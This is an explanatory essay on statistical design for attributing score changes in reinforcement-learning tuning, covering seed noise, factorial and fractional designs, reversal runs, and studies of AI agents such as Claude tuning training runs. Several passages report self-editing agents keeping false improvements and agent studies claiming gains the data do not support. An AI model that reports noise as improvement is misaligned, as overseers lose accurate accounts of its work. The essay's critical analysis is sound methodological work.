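Suppose an engineer tries five reward edits that do nothing, with one run each and the usual 5-point seed noise, and records the best score, a lucky 66, as the new baseline. The true mean is still 60. The next hyperparameter edit raises it to 65, but a single run with that edit beats 66 only 42% of the time. Averaging over five seeds lowers the chance to 33%, because the average tends to be closer to 65. If the engineer also measures the baseline again on five new seeds, the edit scores higher than the baseline about 94% of the time.

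Agents that edit their own instructions or code have the same problem, and two studies have measured it. *PACE* (2026) found that agents that kept every apparent improvement averaged 13.3 to 20.7 changes per run, and that 72–100% of these were false improvements by a stricter test. The smallest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy on held-out tasks. When changes had to pass a statistical test, agents made fewer than one per run. With the study's own test, accuracy stayed at the baseline, so the test prevented the damage but brought no improvement. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), the search recorded a gain after trying each version once per task, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers tried each version eight times.

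A second run filters out fewer false gains than it seems to. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, and accepts a smaller gain if a run with a second seed also beats the current best. If the recorded best score equals its true mean, an edit that does nothing still passes about 26% of the time. About 2% of the time it passes through a large chance gain, and about 24% of the time through a smaller one that the second run happens to confirm. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) is stricter. It measures seed noise on a fixed baseline, then reruns the top few configurations on seeds that were not used in the search. An engineer can likewise rerun each accepted edit on new seeds and use only the new average as the next baseline.

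### Several changes in one step

An iteration that edits only the reward can still change five reward weights. As when the reward and hyperparameters change together, the comparison then shows only the combined effect, and one change may have helped while another did harm. The same is true of a hyperparameter iteration that changes both the learning rate and the batch size.

Making several changes in one iteration is reasonable when the engineer wants to know only whether the combination works. To measure the effect of each change, the engineer needs a separate iteration for each reward weight and another for the overall scale of the reward.

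### Reversal runs

Psychologists who study one patient at a time often use an ABAB design. They record the patient's behaviour without the treatment (A), introduce the treatment (B), withdraw it (A) and introduce it again (B). If the improvement comes and goes with the treatment, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

An engineer can use the same idea by going back to the old reward after accepting a new one and training again from scratch on fresh seeds. Suppose the average score was 60 before the reward edit and 70 after it, but retraining with the old reward now gives 69. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a software update or a fixed simulator bug. If retraining with the old reward gives 60 again, there is much stronger evidence that the edit caused the gain.

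An engineer who can plan all the runs in advance can get similar protection by randomizing their order. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, suggests random order because a provider may change its model while the researcher is still collecting data. Reversals suit projects where each edit depends on the last result.

Changing the reward back within one continuous run is much less informative. A robot that has learned to walk under the new reward may keep walking when the old one returns, so the score can stay high even if the robot needed the new reward to learn. The same problem arises in medical trials when a treatment teaches patients a lasting skill.

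Later edits also change what a reversal measures. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the first accepted change added feedforward layers to the classifier and raised accuracy by 21.41 points. In experiment 39, after many other improvements, removing the feedforward layers lowered accuracy by only 1.07 points. If both experiments concerned the same layers, the two numbers are simple effects at very different settings, and neither is wrong. For the same reason, reverting the reward after the engineer has kept both edits makes a different comparison from the first. It trains Y01, the missing configuration, and so also reveals the interaction.

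### Settling the reward first

Many projects use staging instead of strict alternation. They settle the reward first, then tune everything else without returning to the reward. Staging also keeps reward changes separate from hyperparameter changes, but the engineer chooses the reward under hyperparameters that are about to be replaced.

Cai and Yu (2026), in *Learning to Cut*, give a clear example. They worked on Benders decomposition, a method for large planning problems such as where to build charging stations. It splits the problem into a master problem and many small ones. In each round the small problems supply constraints, called cuts, which make the master problem more accurate but slower to solve. An RL agent chooses K of the 100 available cuts and receives the reward

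$$r_t=\alpha F_t+\beta L_t-\lambda$$

where F measures progress towards the solution, L is minus the time spent on the master problem (in units of 0.1 seconds), and λ is a penalty for each round. Cai and Yu fixed β at 0.001 and tried three values each of α and λ. They trained five agents on each of the nine rewards and compared them by solution time, remaining error and number of rounds, which stay comparable when the reward changes. The best reward had α = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. They then fixed it and compared K = 10, 20 and 30, again with five runs each, and chose 10. (K is part of the agent's task and not a setting of the training algorithm, but the order of work is the same.)

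The final agent solved the smaller test problems up to about five times as fast as the standard method, so the choices work in combination, but the individual choices are less certain. Each winning value is the smallest one tried, so even smaller values might be better. Reducing α and λ together also makes solution time count for more relative to the other two terms, and the winning reward gives time the greatest relative weight of the nine. The reward result may therefore mean that β should be larger.

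The best λ may also depend on K, because λ penalises every round and K affects how many rounds the agent needs. If the first stage used K = 10, the chosen reward is also the best of the nine at the final K. If it used 20 or 30, strict alternation would require testing the nine rewards again, which would take another 45 runs. Cai and Yu do not report doing so.

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) built a similar order into an agent that works on machine-learning problems. The agent gets credit for thorough hyperparameter tuning only late in its budget, so that it explores widely first. It therefore avoids tuning ideas that it will later abandon, but it may also abandon a good idea that only needed a different learning rate.

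*Agent²*, the system from Wei and colleagues, has broader stages. A language model first edits the observations, the actions and the reward, and then the algorithm, the network and the hyperparameters. Each stage allows three or five iterations and keeps the best score. On a simulated humanoid trained with SAC, the score rose from 4,683 to 6,081 in the first stage and to 6,788 in the second. The reward alone may not explain the first gain, since the observations and actions could also change. The same problem applies to the hyperparameters in the second stage, where the algorithm and network could change too, and that gain was measured only after the first stage's changes. The stages also aren't fully separate, because the second stage's instructions list reward normalisation among the settings to tune.

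Wei and colleagues report that the first stage improved 83% of cases and the second 67%. The first figure is close to what chance would produce if each baseline was a single run. If no edit had any effect, the best of five new runs would beat the baseline five times out of six, and allowing for the cases with only three iterations lowers the expected rate to about 82%. For the second stage, chance would produce improvements in about 45% of cases, so 67% is stronger evidence. The size of the gains is better evidence than their number, but one of the largest gains depends on the choice of baseline. The four-legged Ant trained with TD3, another RL algorithm, improved by 55% from a baseline of 3,854. Elsewhere the paper gives that baseline as 4,823, which makes the gain 24%.

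### The quadruped study

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* documents a longer sequence of edits, in which Claude tuned the training of a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground over 14 waves and more than 70 experiments. A human chose the general direction. Claude spent the first six waves mostly diagnosing why the simulator kept freezing. In the later waves it tuned the reward, and in several of them it changed one weight at a time. The task metric was velocity error, the difference between the robot's target speed and its actual speed, so lower is better.

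| Run | Wave | Main change | Mean reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp039 | 8 | Moderate penalties, tracking weights 5.0 and 2.5 | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| exp043 | 9 | Tracking weights 7.0 and 3.5 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| exp052 | 10 | Gait weight reduced from 1.0 to 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| exp053 | 10 | Height penalty −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| exp058 | 11 | Gait weight 0.5, height penalty −10, orientation penalty −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
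| exp063 | 12 | As exp058, with a stronger penalty on uneven foot timing | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| exp066 | 13 | Tracking weights 8.0 and 4.0 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The study shows why the task metric has to stay fixed. In exp066, the weights on following the commanded speed were about 14% higher than in exp063. The mean reward rose by 13.5%, roughly what the new weights would produce with no change in behaviour, while the velocity error worsened from 0.263 to 0.282. An agent that ranked runs by reward would have kept exp066, but the reward was identified in the study as inflated.

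However, the single changes in the late waves are all to reward weights, so the study is not an example of alternating between reward and hyperparameters. The nearest thing to a hyperparameter edit came earlier, when the agent reduced the number of simulated robots to find out why runs were freezing. The study therefore provides some evidence for telling the effects of different reward weights apart, but almost none for telling reward effects from hyperparameter effects.

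Some steps also changed more than one thing. Between exp039 and exp043, both tracking weights rose, and the reported training length increased from 991 to 2,000 PPO rounds. The improvement from 0.29 to 0.27 may be partly or wholly due to the extra training. Wave 11 then combined three settings, but there is no separately reported score for the orientation penalty from wave 10.

According to the study, wave 10 found two improvements and wave 11 combined them, but the errors don't clearly support this. In wave 10, the gait edit scored 0.271 and the height penalty 0.275, against 0.27 for exp043. That 0.27 is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.265 to 0.275. The gait edit may therefore have helped or hurt slightly, and the height penalty at best made no difference. If exp043 scored exactly 0.270, each edit alone made the robot worse, yet a combination that included both reached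 0.266. That would resemble World C, and a strict keep-if-better rule would have missed the combination. But the lower error could just as easily be due to noise or the orientation penalty.

The agent had already used the height and orientation penalties in wave 7, when it set both to −10 and the penalty on contact forces to −0.1. The robots fell immediately in every episode, which the study attributed to the "aggressive penalties". But the best configurations in waves 11 and 12 also used −10 for height and orientation, so those two values alone don't make the robots fall. The contact penalty may have caused the failure, since the later waves used only −0.01 or −0.02. Or penalties of −10 may be harmful only when the tracking rewards are weaker. Adding the −0.1 contact penalty to exp063 and changing nothing else would be a good first test.

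The final improvements are also small. From exp058 to exp063, the error fell by 0.003, or about 1%, and the study gives no estimate of seed noise. It reports reproducing exp063 five times but names only three runs (exp063, exp064 and exp072). All three have an error of 0.263, and exp072 also has the same mean reward as exp063, 153.4. Runs with different seeds seldom agree that closely. The study does not state its seeds, so the replays may have reused one. If so, they show that the software was repeatable, but not how much the result would vary with another seed.

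Exp072 replayed the best configuration after two more waves of edits and is the closest the study comes to a reversal run. It suggests that nothing else in the software had changed in the meantime. With new seeds, it could also have tested whether 0.263 was a lucky result.

The study also reports conflicting results for the tracking weights. In its list of runs, the error is 0.29 with weights of 5.0 and 2.5 and 0.27 with weights of 7.0 and 3.5, so the stronger weights seem to help. In its discussion of reward scale, the error is about 0.29 with the weaker weights and about 0.32 with the stronger ones, so the stronger weights seem to hurt. The figures may come from different runs or different points in training. Every later best configuration kept the stronger weights, so a wrong choice here would have carried through the rest of the search. Training exp063 with tracking weights of 5.0 and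 2.5 on several new seeds would show which weights suit the final configuration.

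## Testing all four combinations in a factorial experiment

An alternating design leaves one of the four configurations untrained, and in World C the engineer may never reach the one that scores 75. A factorial design trains every combination of the old or new reward with the old or new hyperparameters, using n seeds for each. Ronald Fisher developed such designs in the 1920s for agricultural trials, in which a plot of land might get one fertiliser, another, both or neither.

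The engineer can calculate every effect by subtracting the four averages, Y00, Y10, Y01 and Y11, from one another. Unlike a double edit, the experiment gives a different result in each of the three worlds.

| | Main effect of reward edit | Main effect of hyperparameter edit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| World B | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| World C | 6 | 9 | 22 |

Seed noise blurs these numbers, and it blurs the interaction more than the main effects.

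### How many seeds each effect needs

If scores vary between seeds with variance σ², the average of n runs has variance σ²/n. The variances of independent averages add up, whether the averages are added or subtracted, and multiplying a quantity by ½ multiplies its variance by ¼. A main effect is half of a sum and difference of four averages, and the interaction is the same kind of expression without the half:

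$$\mathrm{Var}(M_R)=\tfrac14\cdot\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad \mathrm{Var}(I)=\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

A simple effect is the difference between two averages, so its variance is 2σ²/n. Suppose σ is 5 points and the engineer wants a standard error of 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.

| Quantity | Variance | Seeds per configuration | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | σ²/n | 7 | 28 |
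| Simple effect | 2σ²/n | 13 | 52 |
| Interaction | 4σ²/n | 25 | 100 |

The interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times as many runs to detect as reliably, and an interaction half as large needs 16 times as many. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, treats half the size of the main effect as a reasonable default. For example, a reward edit might add 15 points under the old hyperparameters and 25 under the new ones. The main effect is the average of the two, 20 points, and the interaction is the difference, 10 points.

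Gelman also shows that an experiment with an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant main effect has only a 10% chance of finding an interaction half that size. The interaction estimates that do reach significance are on average more than three times the true size. If the standard error of the main effect is 2 points, significant estimates of a true 2.8-point interaction would average nearly 10 points.

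The interactions that matter most to an engineer are easier to detect than these figures suggest. The two simple effects of an edit are its main effect plus and minus half the interaction, so they have opposite signs only if the interaction is more than twice the main effect. An interaction that large is also easier to detect than the main effect. In World C, with seven seeds per configuration, the reward edit has a main effect of 6 (standard error 1.9) and the interaction is 22 (standard error 3.8), so the 28 runs would almost certainly reveal the reversal. Small interactions take far more runs to detect, but they seldom change which configuration the engineer should keep.

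Engineers often measure a reward edit's effect first and then test whether new hyperparameters weaken it, which can take many more runs. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates that if a two-group study used 100 subjects in total, a two-by-two study needs 800 to show, with the same statistical power, that a second factor reduces the effect by 70%. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who needed 10 runs to detect the reward edit's effect would need about 80 to show that the new hyperparameters reduce it by 70%.

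According to some accounts, a factorial experiment has equal power for main effects and interactions. These accounts use a convention that halves both the interaction and its standard error, so the evidence from a given set of scores is unchanged. Power is equal only when the halved interaction is as large as the main effect. If it is as large as the main effect of each edit, as with scores of 60, 60, 60 and 75, neither edit has any effect alone. *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* describes much smaller interactions as more likely and recommends planning larger samples for them.

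### Why three configurations can cost more than four

Training only the baseline and the two single edits takes more runs than the factorial to reach the same precision, even though it tests one fewer combination. With m runs of each, the estimated effect of either edit has variance 2σ²/m. Matching the factorial's σ²/n requires m = 2n, or 6n runs in total against 4n. In the example with a target standard error of 2, that means 39 runs instead of 28. Giving the shared baseline more runs than the edits reduces the total only to about 5.8n.

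The factorial experiment needs fewer runs than the three-configuration experiment for the same precision because it uses every run in both comparisons. To estimate the reward edit's main effect, the engineer compares all 2n runs with the new reward to all 2n runs with the old one. Each group has equal numbers of runs with the old and new hyperparameters, so the effect of the hyperparameter edit cancels out. The engineer then regroups the same 4n runs by hyperparameters to estimate the hyperparameter edit's main effect. In the three-configuration experiment, the runs with only the hyperparameter edit are not used to estimate the effect of the reward edit.

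This saving assumes no interaction, so that an edit's main effect equals its effect at the baseline. If there is an interaction, the two experiments estimate different effects, and the three-configuration experiment would miss the winning combination in World C. An engineer who wants only the two baseline effects would do better with three configurations, because with the same 4n runs each estimate has a variance of 1.5σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n in the factorial.

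### Handling more than two edits

Each additional edit doubles the number of combinations. An engineer who changes five reward weights and four hyperparameters would have to test 2⁹ = 512 configurations. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026), a study of experiments on digital platforms, notes that classical factorial experiments typically use at most about four factors for this reason.

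The simplest remedy is to treat all five reward changes as one edit and all four hyperparameter changes as another, which brings the experiment back to four configurations. This bundling separates the effect of the reward changes from that of the hyperparameter changes, but it can't tell one reward weight's effect from another's. The engineer can split the more interesting bundle in a second experiment. Any change in the overall reward scale belongs in the same bundle as the hyperparameter it duplicates, for the reasons given earlier.

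A full factorial is often practical with only four edits. Running each of the 16 configurations with one seed gives every main effect a standard error of 2.5 points when σ is 5. Testing the four edits separately against a baseline would take 40 runs for the same precision.

A fractional factorial experiment trains only a chosen subset of the configurations. Suppose the four edits change a robot's speed weight, energy weight, learning rate and clipping range. One possible half fraction contains the eight configurations with an even number of new settings.

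| Run | Speed weight | Energy weight | Learning rate | Clipping range | Speed weight matches learning rate | Energy weight matches clipping range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old | old | yes | yes |
| 2 | new | old | old | new | no | no |
| 3 | old | new | old | new | yes | yes |
| 4 | new | new | old | old | no | no |
| 5 | old | old | new | new | no | no |
| 6 | new | old | new | old | yes | yes |
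| 7 | old | new | new | old | no | no |
| 8 | new | new | new | new | yes | yes |

Each setting is new in four runs and old in four, and the other three edits are balanced within each group, so no main effect gets mixed up with another. But some interactions do get mixed up, as the last two columns show. Suppose the robot scores 70 when the speed weight and learning rate are both old or both new, and 60 otherwise. Runs 1, 3, 6 and 8 then score 70. The same runs would score 70 if the energy weight and clipping range had to match instead. No amount of data from these eight configurations can separate the two effects, which statisticians call aliases.

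The complete list of aliases for this fraction is short:

| Effect | Alias |
|---|---|
| Speed weight × learning rate | Energy weight × clipping range |
| Speed weight × clipping range | Energy weight × learning rate |
| Speed weight × energy weight | Learning rate × clipping range |
| Each main effect | The interaction of the other three edits |

In the first two rows, every interaction is between a reward weight and a hyperparameter, so the engineer can detect that the reward and the hyperparameters depend on each other without knowing which pair is responsible. The exception is when two aliased interactions cancel. Testing one more configuration can identify the responsible pair in the example above. With new values for everything except the clipping range, the robot scores 70 if the speed weight and learning rate have to match, and 60 if the energy weight and clipping range have to match.

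A double edit is also a half fraction, in this case of the two-by-two design. It is a bad choice because the difference Y11 − Y00 equals the sum of the two main effects, so each main effect is aliased with the other. The eight-run design moves the confounding to effects that are less likely to be large. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* points out that fractional designs rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few effects matter.

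The case for fractional factorials is weaker in RL when there are few edits. With four edits, running half of the 16 configurations with two seeds each takes 16 runs and estimates the main effects as precisely as running all 16 with one seed each. The full factorial has no aliases, while the half fraction gives a direct estimate of seed noise. Fractions become more useful with nine edits, where running all 512 configurations takes too many runs even with one seed each.

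### A quarter of a million agents

The largest experiment of this general type in RL could not test every combination. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied more than 50 design choices in a training algorithm, including the learning rate, network size and discount factor. They trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, but a full factorial with just two options for each of 50 choices would have needed about 10¹⁵ configurations.

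Randomising every choice at once did not work, because most agents then hardly learned. One very bad value is enough to ruin a run, and the chance of drawing at least one rises with the number of choices. If each of 50 choices had a 5% chance of getting such a value, only about 8% of configurations would have none. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead divided the choices into eight groups whose members they expected to interact. In each experiment they randomised one group and kept the other choices at a configuration known to work well. They put the learning rate in every group because they expected it to interact with many other choices, and they warned that varying a single choice can be misleading.

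For each value of a choice, they reported the 95th percentile of performance across the sampled configurations rather than an ordinary main effect. This is roughly what an engineer would get by trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group and keeping the best, so it is close to the retuned comparison described earlier. By this measure, the discount factor was among the most important hyperparameters, and PPO's objective did best on four of the five robots. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on two robots and harmful on a third.

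Random sampling spreads the confounding thinly across many combinations instead of placing it in known aliases. But the grouping cannot detect interactions between choices in different groups, except those involving the learning rate. The study also never changed the reward, so it supports the method more than any conclusion about reward edits.

### Recent experiments that vary both sides

Few studies cross rewards with optimiser settings, and the closest ones had other aims. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) evaluated each of its reward functions over a full grid of learning rates and exploration rates. This is a factorial design, but the study used it to compare the reward functions fairly, not to estimate interactions. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained language models in more than 40 configurations that varied in model size, learning rate and entropy coefficient.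 The entropy coefficient matters only relative to the reward scale, so varying it is similar to rescaling the reward.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, did measure how the effect of a reward edit depends on the rest of the training setup. Their agent has to find an invisible path through a grid and remember it, because each wrong step sends it back to the start. They crossed four rewards with five types of memory network, with and without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, and trained 10 seeds of each combination, or 400 runs. The task metric was the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal. Here are the results for one network, GatedDeltaNet:

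| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal | 17% | 63% |
| Reward for progress along the path | 67% | 65% |

Rewarding progress alone adds 50 points and the bonus alone adds 46, so an engineer who had tested each separately might have expected 113% from the pair. The pair scored 65%, an interaction of −48 points. The interaction's standard error is about 4 points, based on the reported spread between seeds. Both edits seem to solve the same problem, getting the agent to explore the path, so using both is no better than using one.

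In an analysis of variance across all 400 runs, the reward accounted for 19% of the variation in scores, the bonus for 19%, and the interaction between them for 16%. The interaction between the reward and the network accounted for only 4%. These shares depend on which rewards are included, as Lewontin's criticism of averages implies, and Malegaonkar and colleagues chose their four to differ sharply.

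The bonus is also hard to classify as a reward or a hyperparameter, because engineers usually tune its coefficient as a training setting, like the entropy coefficient, but the program adds the bonus to the reward. The learning rate and other optimiser settings stayed fixed, so the 16% is not an estimate of how strongly those settings interact with reward weights.

A two-by-two comparison of training settings produced a pattern closer to World C. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model should switch to another. They measured how many groups of attempts had to contain a successful switch before a run was likely to learn to switch. Adding a strong KL penalty multiplied that number by about 1.5, and so did dividing advantages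 by the group's standard deviation. With both changes, the number was about the same as with neither, whereas it would have been 2.25 times as high if the two effects had multiplied.

Someone who tested each change alone would have rejected both, although together they were harmless. The comparison used 70 runs for each of the four combinations, far more than most tuning projects can run. It also used a KL coefficient of 1, much higher than the 0.04 the paper cites as common, so the cancellation may not occur at ordinary settings.

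A two-by-two experiment measures effects only at the values tested. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a language model with separate lower and upper clipping ranges, testing five lower values with three upper values. Whatever the upper range, entropy exploded at a lower range of 0.1 but not at 0.15. An engineer who compared only 0.15 with 0.3 would have missed the explosion at 0.1. Adding a configuration halfway between the old and new settings can reveal some curvature, but not an abrupt change outside the tested range.

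### Seeds, machines and statistical models

None of the four configurations depends on another's result, so the engineer can train them all in parallel, which also protects the comparison from software updates between runs. The engineer should still spread the configurations across machines, because putting every run with the new reward on newer hardware would confound the reward edit with the hardware.

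Using the same n seeds in all four configurations may reduce the noise. Each seed then forms a block, and anything that raises all four of its scores equally cancels out of every effect. If a share ρ of the seed variance is common to the block in this way, the variance of a main effect falls to

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

With ρ = 0.5, a standard error of 2 points would require four seeds per configuration instead of seven. But ρ may be close to zero in RL, because a new reward or learning rate changes the policy at the first update, so runs with the same seed soon collect different experience. The engineer can check this by seeing whether seeds that do well in one configuration also do well in the others.

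Pretrained models make more promising blocks because differences between them last throughout training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues pretrained 10 base models and trained each once in every arm of their later experiments. Even so, the same base model could learn the habit with one group size and fail to learn it with another. If blocking doesn't help, it widens the confidence intervals by only about 3% with five seeds.

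A mixed-effects model is the usual way to analyse blocks. It adds a random term s for each seed k to the regression introduced earlier:

$$Y_{ijk}=\beta_0+\beta_R R_i+\beta_H H_j+\beta_{RH}R_iH_j+s_k+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here i and j index the reward and the hyperparameters, and ε is the remaining noise. If every seed has a score in all four configurations, the model gives the same effect estimates as simple subtraction. The model is more useful when some scores are missing or when each trained agent has many test scores. In the second case, each training run needs its own random term, so that the software doesn't count test episodes as separate training runs.

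### Collapsed runs

The variance formulas assume that seeds scatter evenly around each average, but RL runs often either succeed or fail outright. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, agents took about 425 steps on average to reach a goal, but most took about 500 and some only 250. In an experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, 138 of 210 runs learned none of the nine puzzle rules, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 were in between.

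For such runs, the success rate is often a better outcome measure than the average score, but estimating it takes many seeds. With 10 runs per configuration and success rates near 50%, the interaction has a standard error of about 32 percentage points, so only a very large interaction would be detectable.

Dropping failed runs is usually wrong. Suppose the new hyperparameters give seven runs that score 80 and three that collapse to 0, while the old ones average 60. The new average is 56, so the change lowers the score by 4 points. If the engineer discards the collapsed runs, the change appears to raise it by 20. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude poor performers because they know of genes that cause the problem, but RL researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify doing so. The engineer can restart a run with the same seed if a power cut stopped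 it, but the score of a run that collapsed because the policy diverged is part of the result.

Additivity also fails when training collapses. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for each wrong step, every type of network scored zero without a bonus, because the agents learned to stay on squares they knew were safe. Another harmful edit would have looked harmless, because the score couldn't fall any further. An edit that ends the collapse raises the score sharply, by an amount that depends little on the size of the edit. Per step, one bonus was 2.6 times the penalty and another only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered to almost the same score with each, 58% and 59%.

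Changing the scale can remove an interaction caused by floors and ceilings. On a second memory task, the bonus reduced the variance between the five networks' average success rates by about three quarters. The reduction almost disappeared when Malegaonkar and colleagues converted the success rates to log-odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%. They also counted the seeds that learned the task, which doesn't depend on the scale. With the bonus, three of the networks went from no successful seeds out of 10 to all 10, while a fourth fell from nine to seven.

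## Reverting edits after the search to find which ones mattered

An engineer can also leave attribution until the search is over. During the search, each iteration may change anything, double edits included, and the engineer keeps whatever raises the task metric. Afterwards, the engineer undoes one edit at a time from the final configuration and measures how far the score falls. This method, called leave-one-out reversion, uses no runs to explain discarded edits. A search that tries double edits can also reach the score of 75 in World C, which strict alternation misses.

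### One reverted configuration per edit

1. List every setting that differs between the original and the final configuration.
2. Train the final configuration again on fresh seeds and average the scores.
3. Restore one setting to its original value, leave everything else alone, and train on several seeds.
4. Subtract the new average from the final configuration's average. The difference is the loss from reverting that edit.
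5. Put the edit back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.
6. Remove all the edits that seemed to do nothing, together, and check that the score holds.

Without the fresh seeds in step 2, any luck in the winner's recorded score would make every edit look more valuable by the same amount. Every comparison uses the final configuration's average, so extra runs of that configuration make all of them more precise. For k edits, the most efficient split gives the final configuration about √k times as many seeds as each reverted one, or three times as many for nine edits.

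Reverting nine edits one at a time requires nine configurations, compared with 512 for a full factorial. If the engineer only wants to separate the effect of the reward from that of the hyperparameters, two reverted configurations are enough, however many edits the search made. One restores all the old reward weights, and the other restores all the old hyperparameters. With the original and final configurations, they complete the two-by-two design.

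### Losses that do not add up to the gain

In World C, the final score is 75. Reverting the reward gives 58, a loss of 17, and reverting the hyperparameters gives 55, a loss of 20. The losses add up to 37, although the whole search gained only 15 points. The reason is that each loss includes the full interaction:

$$(Y_{11}-Y_{01})+(Y_{11}-Y_{10})=(Y_{11}-Y_{00})+I=15+22$$

With more edits, the sum of the losses from reverting each edit counts every interaction between two edits twice and every interaction among three edits three times, so the losses can't serve as shares of the gain. Each loss still correctly measures what the engineer would lose by removing that one edit now.

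Redundant edits produce the opposite error. Suppose the score is 60 with neither edit and 75 with either one or both. Reverting either edit alone leaves the score at 75, so both look useless, but reverting both loses all 15 points. The maze experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues came close to this. For the GatedDeltaNet network, the progress reward and the exploration bonus together added 48 points, but reverting each one alone would give estimated gains of 2 and −2 points, respectively.

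Reverting edits one at a time can also make a pair of edits look valuable when the pair has no effect. In the earlier example with plain policy gradient, doubling the reward scale and halving the learning rate left the score at 60. Reverting only the reward scale lowers it to 52 and reverting only the learning rate lowers it to 45, so each edit seems essential even though the two together didn't improve the score. Settings that compensate for each other should be reverted together.

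Adding each edit alone to the original configuration as well can catch all three problems. For nine edits, this brings the total to 20 configurations. The performance lost by reverting an edit at the end, minus the performance gained by adding it alone at the start, is the sum of all its interactions with the other edits. A large difference shows that the edit interacts with at least one other edit, but a small difference is weaker evidence of independence because interactions with different signs can cancel.

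### Reversion in a spacecraft study

Amit Jain and Richard Linares built leave-one-out reversion into AutoResearch, the system they describe in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tuned the training of a neural network that steers a spacecraft. Claude could change several hyperparameters in each proposal. It saw the earlier configurations and their scores, but not the baseline or the target.

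In the first task, the spacecraft had 800 seconds to reach a target, and the metric was its average final distance from the target. Jain and Linares measured seed noise by training a fixed baseline with ten seeds. The average miss was 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation σ of 0.26. After 57 experiments, the agent's best single run missed by 0.094 metres. Jain and Linares then retrained the leading candidates on fresh seeds. A configuration with a narrower network than the best run's was more reproducible, averaging 0.101 metres over ten seeds with a standard deviation of 0.007.

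To pass, a configuration had to beat the baseline by at least 2σ, or 0.52 metres, and be feasible on every seed. This one beat it by 3.94 metres, about 15σ. The system then restored each changed hyperparameter to its default and applied these rules:

| Result of restoring the default | Decision |
|---|---|
| One run is worse by σ or more | Keep the edit |
| Two runs average within 0.5σ of the final configuration | Drop the edit |
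| Two runs average better by 0.5σ or more | Drop the edit and flag a possible interaction |
| Two runs average worse by 0.5σ to σ | Keep the edit, to be safe |

Five edits mattered: the number of demonstrations, the length of training, the learning rate, and the network's width and depth. The other four (batch size, weight decay, gradient clipping and the activation function) seemed to have no effect, but reverting all four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. The simplified configuration failed the final check, so the system kept all nine edits.

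Jain and Linares conclude that the four edits matter only in combination, but their numbers don't establish this. Half of σ is 0.13 metres, more than the entire final error, so a reversion that raised the error from 0.10 to 0.23 metres would still count as having no effect. If the four edits were independent and each reduced the error by about 0.023 metres, each would appear to have no effect when reverted alone, and reverting all four would produce the observed rise of 0.091 metres. The simplified configuration still beat the baseline by nearly 15σ, so it must have failed the final check's other condition, that it still meet the task's target.

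However, σ comes from the baseline, where errors are 40 times larger than in the final configuration. As a percentage of the average error, the noise was almost the same in both, 6.4% for the baseline and 6.9% for the final configuration, so comparing percentages or logarithms of the error would have been fairer. If the four edits contributed equally on that scale, reverting each one would raise the error by about 17%, more than twice the noise of a single run.

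In the second task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a zone around the other craft. The score was the final distance plus ten times the share of time spent inside the zone, so lower was better. The baseline averaged 8.45 and the agent's configuration 0.38. Only the number of demonstrations and the length of training were load-bearing. This time the simplified configuration passed, meeting the target of 0.7 and staying outside the zone on every seed tested. σ was 1.55, again a coarse unit, so a reversion could triple the final score and still count as inert. The learning rate had also seemed load-bearing until σ was re-estimated from ten seeds.

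Neither task involved reinforcement learning. The networks learned by imitating the thrust commands of an optimal controller, so there was no reward to edit. The agent could change only hyperparameters and, in the docking task, a few related settings such as a safety filter. The method also applies to reward edits as long as the task metric stays fixed, but finding that five of nine edits mattered in an imitation problem doesn't show how often reward edits matter or how strongly they interact with hyperparameters. The one-run rule would also need care in RL. If the final configuration has a seed noise of σ, a single run with an inert edit reverted has a 16% chance of scoring badly enough for the rule to keep that edit.

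### Build-up tables

Papers on language-model training often work in the other direction, adding changes to a baseline one after another and reporting the score at each step. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a well-known example, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Change added | Side of training | Accuracy (%) | Increment |
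|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping range | Hyperparameter | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise overlong answers | Reward | 41 | +3 |
| Average the loss over tokens instead of answers | Loss | 42 | +1 |
| Replace questions with all right or all wrong answers | Sampling | 50 | +8 |

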